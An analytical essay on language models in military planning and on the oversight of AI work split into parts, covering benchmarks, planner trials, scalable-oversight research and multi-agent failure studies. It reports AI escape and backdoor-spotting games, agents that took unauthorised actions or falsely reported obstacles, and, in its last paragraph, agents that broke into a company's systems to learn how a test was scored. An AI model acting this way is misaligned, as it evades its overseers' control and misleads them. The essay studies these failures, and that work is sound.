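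The checks cover the links between objectives, the timing, the aircraft and a standard list of contents. Neither they nor an audit trail can show that a set of objectives is enough to achieve the objective above them. In the province, the checks would not have revealed the strangers in the families' houses unless "find out who is living there" was on the standard list.

Valente and colleagues describe the kind of mistake that strategies-to-tasks was meant to prevent, in which aircraft destroy an enemy bridge that friendly forces could have used later. "Destroy the bridge" can still have a valid parent goal, such as cutting the enemy's supplies. None of the six checks would catch the mistake unless a planner had written down that the bridge must still be standing when friendly forces arrive.

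The officers also ruled out some checks the researchers had proposed. They thought enforcing doctrine would become a quagmire, and that a check against the rules of engagement would need information that wasn't readily available online. They doubted that anyone could explain how to rank targets. Months later, the researchers learned that a target's priority came from the objectives it served.

Writing the program itself helped make objectives more precise. Officers had been free to type objectives as they liked, but INSPECT needed a fixed form with a verb, an object and limits of time, place or resources. While working out this form, they agreed to forbid objectives like "conduct operations", because that describes nearly everything in an air campaign.

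IKCAP, the research group behind INSPECT, reports on its web page *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid* that the tool later appeared at a 1998 air force experiment and that its developers began moving it into a planning system for operational use. IKCAP also planned to evaluate plans more globally, using information about strategy. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* describes another tool for air campaign planners, which suggests ways to divide an objective and shows the assumptions behind each suggestion. The user can change these assumptions, so someone who knows that the bridge will be needed can object before the aircraft take off.

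### Adding language models

Writing stored methods takes experts a lot of work, but language models can produce plausible ones in seconds. By January 2025, only a few studies had addressed language models in hierarchical planning, according to *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (2025). Two systems from 2025 and 2026 use the models in quite different ways.

ChatHTN, by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, plans from stored methods until it reaches a task it can't break down. It then asks ChatGPT for a list of primitive actions, inserts them and continues planning. In the village example, if ChatHTN had no method for "take the residents to the school", ChatGPT might supply the loading, driving and unloading.

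Since ChatGPT may be wrong, the researchers give every task a stated effect and follow its subtasks with a "verifier task", an action that changes nothing and is possible only if the stated effect is true. If the residents aren't at the school, the plan can't continue and the program has to look for another plan. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that any plan ChatHTN returns will achieve the stated effects of its tasks, however poor ChatGPT's suggestions are.

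The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem each in parcel delivery, household robotics, and the use of a drone to look for disaster survivors and take them to safety. With all its methods in place, ChatHTN solved the problems without consulting ChatGPT. When the researchers made a problem impossible, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but ChatHTN correctly returned no plan. When they removed methods, ChatHTN could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so they allowed five attempts at each problem. The checks worked on these examples, but three problems are too few to judge reliably how often ChatGPT's suggestions are good enough.

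The researchers had carefully written methods that always produced correct plans when used together. They were surprised to find that adding steps from ChatGPT could make a plan fail, even when most of it came from their own methods. ChatHTN therefore checks the result of every method, including those written by people. Similarly, a headquarters that inserts a new unit's plan among established ones might do well to recheck the established plans too.

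In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) keep the planner's stored methods unchanged and use language models to write heuristics. These are short programs that estimate how many actions a partial plan still needs, so that the planner can try the most promising plans first. A bad estimate can slow the search, but it never causes the planner to discard a possibility. It also cannot make an invalid plan valid, because the planner still follows the stored methods.

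The researchers tried nine language models on 180 problems from seven areas. One setup, fixed in advance, solved more problems than either of two general-purpose heuristics in the same planner. The best of the generated heuristics also examined fewer partial plans on most problems. When the researchers counted the best result from any model on each problem, they matched the number solved by PANDA, a leading HTN planner. That comparison overstates the language models' performance, because someone with a new problem doesn't know in advance which model will do best.

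Neither system would save the villagers if the stored methods and effects include only the school. Meneguzzi and colleagues' heuristics would help a planner find the same plan sooner. ChatHTN would confirm that the residents had arrived, because that is the effect someone wrote down. The condition "above the flood line" is easy to add. A staff that asks a language model to derive objectives from a political aim also needs a way to check the result, and a check for "the displaced families return and stay" is much harder to write.

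## Can language models derive objectives and tasks from higher direction?

Some American headquarters already use language models to help with this work. The best public evidence suggests that the models are fairly good at restating what higher headquarters wants, but leave out more than half of the tasks and objectives that experienced planners look for.

The Pentagon has been buying such tools for about two years, but evidence about their quality came later. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several, including Defense Llama, a November 2024 model for strategic planning and generating courses of action (the alternative plans a commander chooses from). CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* criticizes the usual tests for covering commercial work such as coding, which reveals little about how well a military option fits objectives, effects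 and tasks together.

### Ten invented crises

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out from higher direction what its force must achieve. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. Each has a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as the initiating order, intelligence reports, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The experts left some reports unconfirmed and some figures in conflict because a good staff should notice such problems.

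Each model read a packet and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words under twelve headings. A grader then checked the brief against a list of pass/fail items. Of the 1,257 items across the ten crises, 1,100 describe something the brief should contain and 157 describe a mistake it should avoid, such as reporting a suspected Iranian role in an attack as a confirmed fact.

The items carry different weights. A desirable item is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and a mistake costs 5 or 9. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the points available. Suppose a packet had three desirable items, worth 9, 5 and 2, and one mistake worth −9:

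- A brief that meets the first two items and avoids the mistake scores (9 + 5) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.88.
- A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.44.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57. The weakest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 38% right and scored 0.30. The percentages are slightly inflated because they include credit for avoiding mistakes, so a blank page would get about 12% right. Muse Spark met 59% of the desirable items.

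### What the models leave out

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of sixteen of the models to see which desirable items they met:

- 58% when a single document stated the answer
- 49% when the model had to combine several facts
- 33% when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated

The first figure is surprisingly low, since the model only had to copy something down. In one crisis, a table in the packet names seven governments that have offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph with the table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". Another brief by the same model named all seven. The length limit makes it hard to choose what to include, because a 3,000-word brief has about 27 words for each of the 110 desirable items in an average crisis.

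About 60% of the failures on desirable items were omissions. Fewer than 2% involved false or unsupported statements, although the researchers sorted the failures by keyword and couldn't classify 28% of them. A commander who checks such a brief only for false or unsupported statements will therefore miss most of its faults.

The results also varied a good deal between the parts of the brief.

| Part of the brief | Desirable items met |
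|---|---|
| What the force must do and must not do | 71.9% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66.2% |
| Restated mission | 54.9% |
| Known facts | 49.0% |
| Surroundings and threat | 47.5% |
| Risk | 45.8% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 41.5% |
| Forces and resources | 40.9% |
| Objectives, and criteria for comparing courses of action | 39.1% |
| Coming decision points | 38.0% |
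| Information the commander will need | 30.7% |

The models did best when they could take an answer from the packet. They were instructed to give the mission and intent from two levels up and did so fairly reliably, whereas American commanders in exercises often left the higher goals out of their own intent statements. The models did much worse when they had to turn that intent into tasks and objectives.

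They did worst at looking ahead. Most of the briefs described the present situation better than they prepared for a coming decision. For example, a commander who must decide on Friday whether to land troops needs someone to ask on Monday which reports would settle the question.

### Civilian protection and regime change

One of the crises, Gulf Guardian, has a political purpose that a staff could easily lose sight of. After reports of atrocities in Cuba, the American president asks the UN Security Council to authorise a force to protect civilians. When Russia and China veto the resolution, the president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast and warns that the United States will respond forcefully to further killings.

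The military must also prepare plans for operations ashore and for regime change, but may carry them out only if national leaders later decide to. The packet warns planners to keep this work separate from the protective operation, so as not to confirm Cuban, Russian and Chinese claims that the United States wants an invasion.

To pass one item, the brief must describe the conflict between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change, and the need to keep the two apart "in fact and in perception". It fails if it ignores the conflict or makes regime change part of the present operation.

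Suppose a brief lists its essential tasks as "enforce the no-fly zone, protect civilians, prepare to remove the regime". An inspector who traced each task to its source in the packet would find nothing wrong. But the third task would give the operation a second purpose that the president never decided on. Officers planning from the brief might send the landing force to sea with the patrol ships. Other governments would see an invasion fleet, and some might withdraw their offers to take in refugees.

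A brief could also lose the purpose even if every sentence in it were true, by listing the no-fly zone and the regime-change plans in separate sections and never mentioning that one endangers the other.

The paper doesn't give a pass rate for this item, but it describes two related failures in the Claude Opus 5 brief that left out the seven governments. One item required the brief to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's main source of strength. The brief listed the government's weaknesses in one section and proposed publishing evidence of the killings in another, but didn't connect them. For another item, the brief included a question about whether an aircraft carrier group and an amphibious group would be available, but none about whether the plans for going ashore and for regime change were ready. Nor did it connect the question to the advice national leaders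 would need before deciding.

The experts classed the regime-change item as one a model has to infer, but the packet's description of the strategic context gives the answer in almost the same words as the pass condition. If other items have the same problem, the 33% rate for inferred items includes some answers that models could have copied, and the models' rate on real inferences may be lower.

### How far to trust the scores

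OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 graded the briefs using the items and the expected answers, without access to the packets. To check its grading, four planners with credentials in joint military education judged 190 item results from ten briefs.

The planners split two against two on 26 of them. On the other 164, GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority 78% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The planners averaged 0.43 with one another, and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.40 with them. GPT-5.6 therefore agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs, it was more lenient but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

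The grading of mistakes is much less reliable. For 22 of the most serious mistakes, a majority of the planners judged the mistake to be present in two cases, while GPT-5.6 marked it as present in about ten. The wording probably caused some of the difference, because "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and the researchers later corrected thirteen of the items. The models averaged between three and five mistakes a brief by GPT-5.6's count, but that figure is less reliable than the finding about omissions.

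No planning team wrote a brief for comparison, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate would take a week or more, so we can't tell whether a real staff would score higher than 62%. Four planners who often disagree about whether a brief meets an item would be unlikely to write one that meets every item. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown a higher score means a better mission analysis. Showing this would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the packets and judge them.

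The length limit also affects the results. By the paper's counts, 255 of the 540 pooled briefs ran over 3,000 words, and the researchers cut off the excess before grading. The instructions put objectives last, so a brief that follows that order loses its objectives first. The researchers report that the ranking of parts from strong to weak was the same among the 285 uncut briefs, but they give figures only for decision points (36%) and the commander's information needs (28%).

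Without the 3,000-word limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. The models evidently knew more than they had fitted within the limit. A real staff also has to be selective, because a commander won't read everything. Letting models reason for longer changed their scores by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction.

The packets are synthetic because real ones are too sensitive to use, and all ten test one step of American planning. Another benchmark, *WARBENCH* (2026), covers tactical decisions instead. It also found that models did worse in more complicated situations, such as those in cities, and often abandoned doctrine when one side was far stronger than the other.

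Three of the four people who wrote MA-Bench work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the American military. Scale AI's *Decision-Ready AI* advertises that the company "turns any AI model into reliable AI artifacts and workflows", and low scores for unaided models suit that pitch. The team released the packets, items and every graded brief, so outsiders can check the work. But it published no score for Scale AI's own planning agents, which the same method could grade.

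### Extracting intent from orders

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a different use for language models. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency. They start from the fact that an operation order is a text with a fixed layout, in which the higher commanders' intent and the specified tasks have their own places. They suggest the following sequence:

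1. A language model trained on such orders extracts the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, along with the tasks they have specified.
2. It derives the unit's objective and the implied tasks, which nobody ordered but which the unit must do to succeed.
3. Other programs add the latest information about the enemy and the terrain.
4. The system generates courses of action, tests them in a simulated battle and recommends one.
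5. The human commander decides.

They haven't tested any of this and leave validation to future simulations. They say mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage, because errors there lead to flawed courses of action.

The MA-Bench results suggest that the first step would work better than the second. Park and colleagues define implied tasks as those a commander identifies using his own judgement, so a program can't simply extract them from the order. In their example, a unit must secure an area so that the forces behind it can manoeuvre, and the implied task is to secure the road to it.

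Their summary of the mission then reads "Secure Objective 00 and ensure maneuver conditions for follow-on forces". The "and" makes the purpose look like a second task. A commander who can't take the whole area needs to know that he was taking it to help the forces behind him, as our captain needed to know about the bridge. They wrote this example themselves, not with a language model, but a program trained on missions in this form might learn to drop the link between task and purpose.

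Park and colleagues also leave strategy out of their design because it involves diplomacy and politics. A political aim would reach the system only if a higher headquarters had written it into the order.

### Trials with real staffs

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, gave Scale AI a contract for a planning project called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first versions would go to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, to support work such as campaign development and strategic assessment. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* later reported that the Indo-Pacific staff planned to use Thunderforge tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, but the article appeared before that part of the exercise took place.

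Scale AI claims that its tools make mission analysis 36% faster. Its advertisement for an e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same figure to "strategic and operational planning time" in general. But mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it took a fifth of the planning time, a 36% saving on it would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

The 36% figure may come from a proper study. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a trade-press item about the e-book, attributes it to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" that found the output as good as or better than that of control groups. Unless the study becomes public, outsiders can't check who took part or how quality was judged, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. The same caution applies to the claim in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker,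 2026), written on Scale AI's behalf, that the company's agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that in a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were rated viable. But the vendor had cleaned up the data for its system beforehand. diena.lt's *Ar dirbtinis intelektas gali pakeisti generolus?* adds that the trial deliberately put the human planners under stress and that some were working outside their specialty. One had only two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare systems.

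The Nellis trial also did not test the hard part of mission analysis, which is working out what the force should be trying to achieve. People and machines both received a 20-page brief that included the commander's intent, and had to solve set problems such as protecting a damaged warship. A plan counted as "viable" if it could work with the fuel and aircraft available.

In November 2025, US Space Command had more than 70 leaders try three AI tools on its campaign order for 2026. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that each group started with five campaign objectives and that staff checked what the tools wrote. The command hasn't published a measure of the drafts' quality.

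Thirty-two students at the US Army's staff college used an AI tool to test courses of action in a wargame and played nine turns in a day instead of the usual two or so, according to *More than a buzzword*, an account from the military's news service, DVIDS. More turns give students more chances to find a flaw in a plan, but the college doesn't report whether their plans improved.

The army also tried a research system called COA-GPT at a large exercise in California in July 2026. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* gives no performance results, but it reports the programme manager's view that communicating intent clearly to machines, across a scattered team of soldiers and systems, is a major scientific hurdle. His team lets leaders direct the software by drawing on a shared map, though someone still has to explain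 the purpose of the movements they draw.

NATO ACT, the alliance's command for developing its forces, has evaluated a planning tool called Onebrief on unclassified scenarios. The project's public page says the evaluation report is complete but doesn't give the findings.

American commanders have used language models in war for a task further down the hierarchy. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Central Command used Claude, through a platform called Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about their status.

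## Can a purpose be overseen by checking its subtasks?

Central Command's software proposed roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. One officer reviewing them all for 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. He could have judged every target soundly and still not known whether the list as a whole served the purpose of the war. AI researchers expect the same difficulty wherever AI systems produce more work than people can read, or work that no one person can follow. One of their main proposals is for people to judge the parts and for AI systems to help put them together.

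### Dividing the judgement

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. People usually train an AI system by showing it good answers or by rating its answers. Neither works well for a task such as designing a city's public transport, because a person can't reliably recognise the best design and would have to wait years to see how a real one turned out. Trainers could use something easier to measure, such as passengers' satisfaction scores, but the system might then learn to raise the scores without improving the service.

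Suppose a city council has two plans for its buses and wants the one that does more for people without cars. Under iterated amplification, the training would go like this:

1. An official splits the question "Which plan is better?" into smaller questions about usefulness, cost and risk.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the smaller questions, and the official combines their answers into a verdict.
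3. The system learns to give the same verdict by itself.
4. The improved system becomes the official's helper in the next round, so the official can take on harder questions.

At first the system's answers are useless, and it learns only what the official could have worked out alone. After many rounds, it should behave roughly like an enormous team of officials. The council's purpose enters through the official's choices, such as which questions to ask and how many late buses to accept in return for a lower fare, and nobody writes it down as a formula.

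Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, including finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned almost as fast as one that received the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split each puzzle, whereas learning from the answers took tens of millions. But a program written in advance did all the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment is no evidence about whether people can divide real problems this way.

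Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because organisations often achieve much more than individuals, and copies of an AI system should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, and ten of them need only do slightly better than one for the system to have something to learn from. They also expect no trouble with incentives or office politics, because training rewards each copy only for solving the problem in front of it.

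### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of the idea with real people. To judge a summary of a novel, a person normally has to read the novel, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. Their program instead cut each book into passages, about 200 on average, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book.

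People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at different levels. They judged each summary only against the text it was written from. Above the first level, that text was made up of other summaries.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

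The scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level of summaries to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reviewer at the next level, who reads only the summaries, would have no reason to object if the marriage proposal appeared again.

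A summary can also lose something when no step contains an error. In a novel, a butler might slowly come to hate his employer, with each of 100 passages containing one small sign of it, such as a tray set down too hard. A good summary of each passage would leave out the sign, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. The summary of the book, built from these, would then report that the butler unexpectedly poisons his employer. Wu and colleagues warn that a theme can dominate a book and still be lost this way, because each detail is too minor for a chapter summary.

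"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" suggests letting reviewers consult the original text when a summary looks confusing. The study didn't do this, partly because its model could read only a few pages at a time. Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need the book split up, but a person judging the result still needs a way to avoid reading all of it.

### Chains of overseers

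Researchers can also divide supervision by ability, so that a weak but trusted AI system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such chains would work. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

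| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when the other side's general ability is 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figures are estimates for the best chain length in each game, and they fall further as the gap grows.

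A longer chain makes each step easier, because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own ability, but it also adds a step that can fail. Suppose an overseer is 400 points better at the game than an opponent of equal general ability, and the opponent it has to control is 400 points more able. If skill at the game rises point for point with ability, the formula that Engels and colleagues use gives these results:

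- One step succeeds 50% of the time.
- Two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together.
- Four steps succeed 85% of the time each, or 52% together.

So an extra level can help, unlike in the compounding-loss formula for orders, where every level adds loss. But if the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend forms of oversight in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. Debate had this property in their games, because greater ability improved the judges' results but not the debaters'.

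The simulations covered only single steps. The results for chains come from multiplying the single-step results, which assumes that the steps are independent. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and were told to deceive. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, although the trade-off between easier steps and more steps would still apply.

### Faults that lie between the parts

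In the code game, each hidden flaw was in one short program. Engels and colleagues point out that real attackers spread a flaw across several files. For example, one part of a program might record everything users type, to help engineers trace errors, while another sends all records to an outside company for storage. A reviewer could reasonably approve either part alone, but together they send every user's password to the outside company.

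The main objection to supervision by parts is that every part can pass its check while the whole fails, even if nobody means harm. Suppose a council gives each bus route to a different reviewer, who may cut any late service that another route replaces. Routes 4 and 9 both stop at the hospital at midnight, and each reviewer cuts their route's last bus because the other route still runs. Both decisions were right according to the timetable the reviewers had, but nurses on the late shift now have no bus home.

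Engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites research on such accidents, which arise from interactions among controllers, and concludes that checking the components can't replace checking the system.

Supporters of supervision by parts have three possible replies:

- Check the whole as well. For the buses this is easy, because an official can list a few important journeys and see whether each is still possible at midnight.
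- State the assumptions. If the reviewer of Route 4 writes "Route 9 still runs at midnight", someone can compare that with the decision on Route 9.
- Review the breakdown before work starts. An official might notice that passengers choose between the two hospital routes and give both to one reviewer, in line with Simon's advice to divide a system where the links are weakest.

The first reply is the strongest, but it works only where somebody can test the overall result without much effort. People divided the work because they couldn't judge all of it, so they need a few questions about the result that they can answer without redoing the task. The council has such questions, but a government that wants displaced families to return and stay may have to wait a year to find out whether they have.

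Stating assumptions helps only when people or programs can detect that they are making them. Nothing prompted the model that read one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* to note that it was taking "hand" to mean marriage.

Reviewing the breakdown won't help in the butler's case either, because any division of the novel into passages scatters the signs of his hatred. With iterated amplification, there may also be no breakdown to review, because the trained system learns only from the official's combined verdicts and may reach its own in some other way. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient. But inspectors who checked the official's questions would be examining how the system learned, and might find out little about how it now decides.

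### Keeping the original request

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on checking the whole result. It describes a harness of the same name, a program that organises the work of a language model. The harness splits an everyday request, such as researching a topic and turning the results into slides, into as many as six subtasks, which the model works through in order. When the model's record of the work grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary but leaves the user's original request in place. At the end, the model checks the finished product against that request and repairs any faults it finds.

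Zheng and colleagues ran four versions on the same 104 tasks, with another language model grading the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average score | Perfect scores | Zero scores | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 0.771 | 52 | 9 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 54 | 3 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 51 | 2 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 5 | 53.6 |

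The final check on its own raised the score by about as much as splitting did, and took only two extra minutes. Combining it with splitting added another 1.7 points, which is worth less than two perfect tasks out of 104. With differences this small, another run could easily change the order of the top three versions. The full version took almost twice as long as the simplest one and still did worse on 12 tasks.

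Zheng and colleagues designed the harness partly to prevent goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. An agent may forget an early instruction about format by the time it edits the slides. But their experiment measured the quality of the final product, so it can't distinguish drift from lost files or poor writing. To measure drift directly, researchers could start a long task with a simple rule, such as "never use more than ten slides", and record when the agent first breaks it, with and without reminders.

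Keeping the user's request in view resembles the military practice of stating intent two levels up. An agent working on its fourth subtask can still read the request, as our captain can read the brigade commander's intent. Zheng and colleagues kept the request in every version, so they had no agents without it for comparison, and the evidence on officers has the same gap.

A request can also leave out its purpose. An official who asks for "ten slides on late-night bus passengers" may want to persuade the council to keep the hospital bus. If she doesn't say so, an agent could repeat her words in every subtask and still produce slides that support cutting the bus. A commander's intent is meant to supply this missing purpose.

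### When agents delegate to one another

OneDayAgent gives all the subtasks to one model. Many companies instead build teams of AI agents, each with its own role, and in 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published a widely used study of how such teams fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, they organised 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the three groups these fall into:

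- System design: agents violate the specification of their task or role, or have no clear point at which to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: they restart conversations, wander off the task or ignore what others have told them.
- Verification: nobody checks the result properly, or the check is wrong.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same scheme, puts 44% of failures in the first group, 32% in the second and 24% in the third. In an earlier version of the study, human experts examined five frameworks on 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that this version found clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix the problems.

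Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough either, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion with approval. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on models from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's. *ToMAS* (2026) adds that a simpler system generally beats a team of agents on the same budget. This evidence, too, comes largely from older models.

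The newer *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models released in 2026. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 invented scenarios, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had documents the others couldn't see. They could complete a task only by exchanging messages.

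When agents passed on part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval, and some then took actions that nobody had authorised. An inspector who saw only the subtask "renew the software contract" could judge it well done without learning that the customer had set a maximum price.

In 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, an agent reported that it couldn't reach the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched the pages another way. Reports like this led whole teams to stop trying. Not every run would have called for a check, but if agents habitually checked one another's claims, they should have done so in at least some runs.

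Stating assumptions may not be enough to catch faults between the parts. An agent might write "Route 9 still runs at midnight", and the agent in charge of Route 9 might read it and carry on without correcting it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. They conclude that the system around the agents has to carry out the checks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from forecasting in which a series of agents worked on a question in fixed stages. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and no stage was responsible for reviewing the work of earlier stages.

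An overall score can hide these failures, since a team may file the right answer after one agent has leaked a client's secrets. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend also judging each agent separately, by how well it served the person it worked for. The combined result still needs checking, because the nurses' missing bus would show up only in the full timetable, whereas the leak could be found only in the record of what each agent said to whom. The paper's scenarios were designed to reveal kinds of failure, though, and don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use. Agents that work for one employer and share their files should also avoid some of these problems.

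### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that agents need more than better ways to split tasks. They define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting clear roles and limits, making intent clear, and giving the parties ways to establish trust.

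Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from research on human organisations, including the authority gradient, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that it interferes with communication. A senior pilot may overestimate what a junior one knows, and the junior may not dare to object. The researchers suspect AI agents could have both problems, partly because training inclines the agents to please whoever instructs them.

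Another is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI agent will generally do anything that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a request that has gone slightly wrong because it breaks no rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is unclear enough in its context to question it or ask a person. An agent told to cut every late bus with fewer than 15 passengers would then stop before cutting the last bus from the hospital.

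They would also match the amount of supervision to the task. A person can let an agent work alone on tasks that are easy to verify or undo, such as drafting a timetable, but should keep tight control of a step like selling the bus depot.

These suggestions are sensible and address several of the failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, but proposing a framework doesn't show that it works. To test it, researchers would have to run agents with and without the extra questioning, and count how many bad requests it stops and how many good ones it delays. The delays matter because an agent that questioned every routine request would be safe but nearly useless.

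### Officers and AI agents

Much of this advice treats AI agents like junior officers. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) examine how far the comparison holds. They expect the human role to shift from controlling machines to commanding them, and judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command in some settings but not others.

Officers are supposed to share a background that lets them fill in what an order leaves out. Copies of one AI model share far more, since their training is identical, but it is conjecture that they would understand one another perfectly. Identical training doesn't give an agent the information its colleagues have. In Shekkizhar's scenarios, agents asked others to analyse files that only the asker had. The case for relying on shared background is weak for officers too, because Shattuck found no sign that captains who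 had served longer with their commander understood him better.

An officer can question an order, at least in principle. Agents sometimes do too. One of Shekkizhar's agents told another that had asked it for a contract that it didn't have the document and that the other agent probably did. But failure to ask for clarification is one of the 14 documented kinds of failure in agent teams, and it accounts for about 7% of the total in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Officers also stay silent, especially after an experience like that of the lieutenant who lowered his hamlets' grades. The claim that agents ask less often than officers remains a guess without a test that gives both the same unclear orders.

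Correlated errors may be the more serious difference. Suppose five reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same fault about three times in 10,000. If they are copies that always make the same mistake, they will all miss it 20% of the time, and the other four reviewers add nothing to the first. Officers from one staff college also share blind spots, but their different experiences probably make their errors less correlated than those of copies.

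Agents can also talk one another out of a correct answer, as people do in committees. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* records a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared. We can still only guess how much more often copies of one model do this than groups of officers do.

Christiano and colleagues' hope that copies would have no incentives that needed managing also looks doubtful. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Training can give an agent an interest in its score, much as career concerns gave officers in Vietnam an interest in the body counts they reported.

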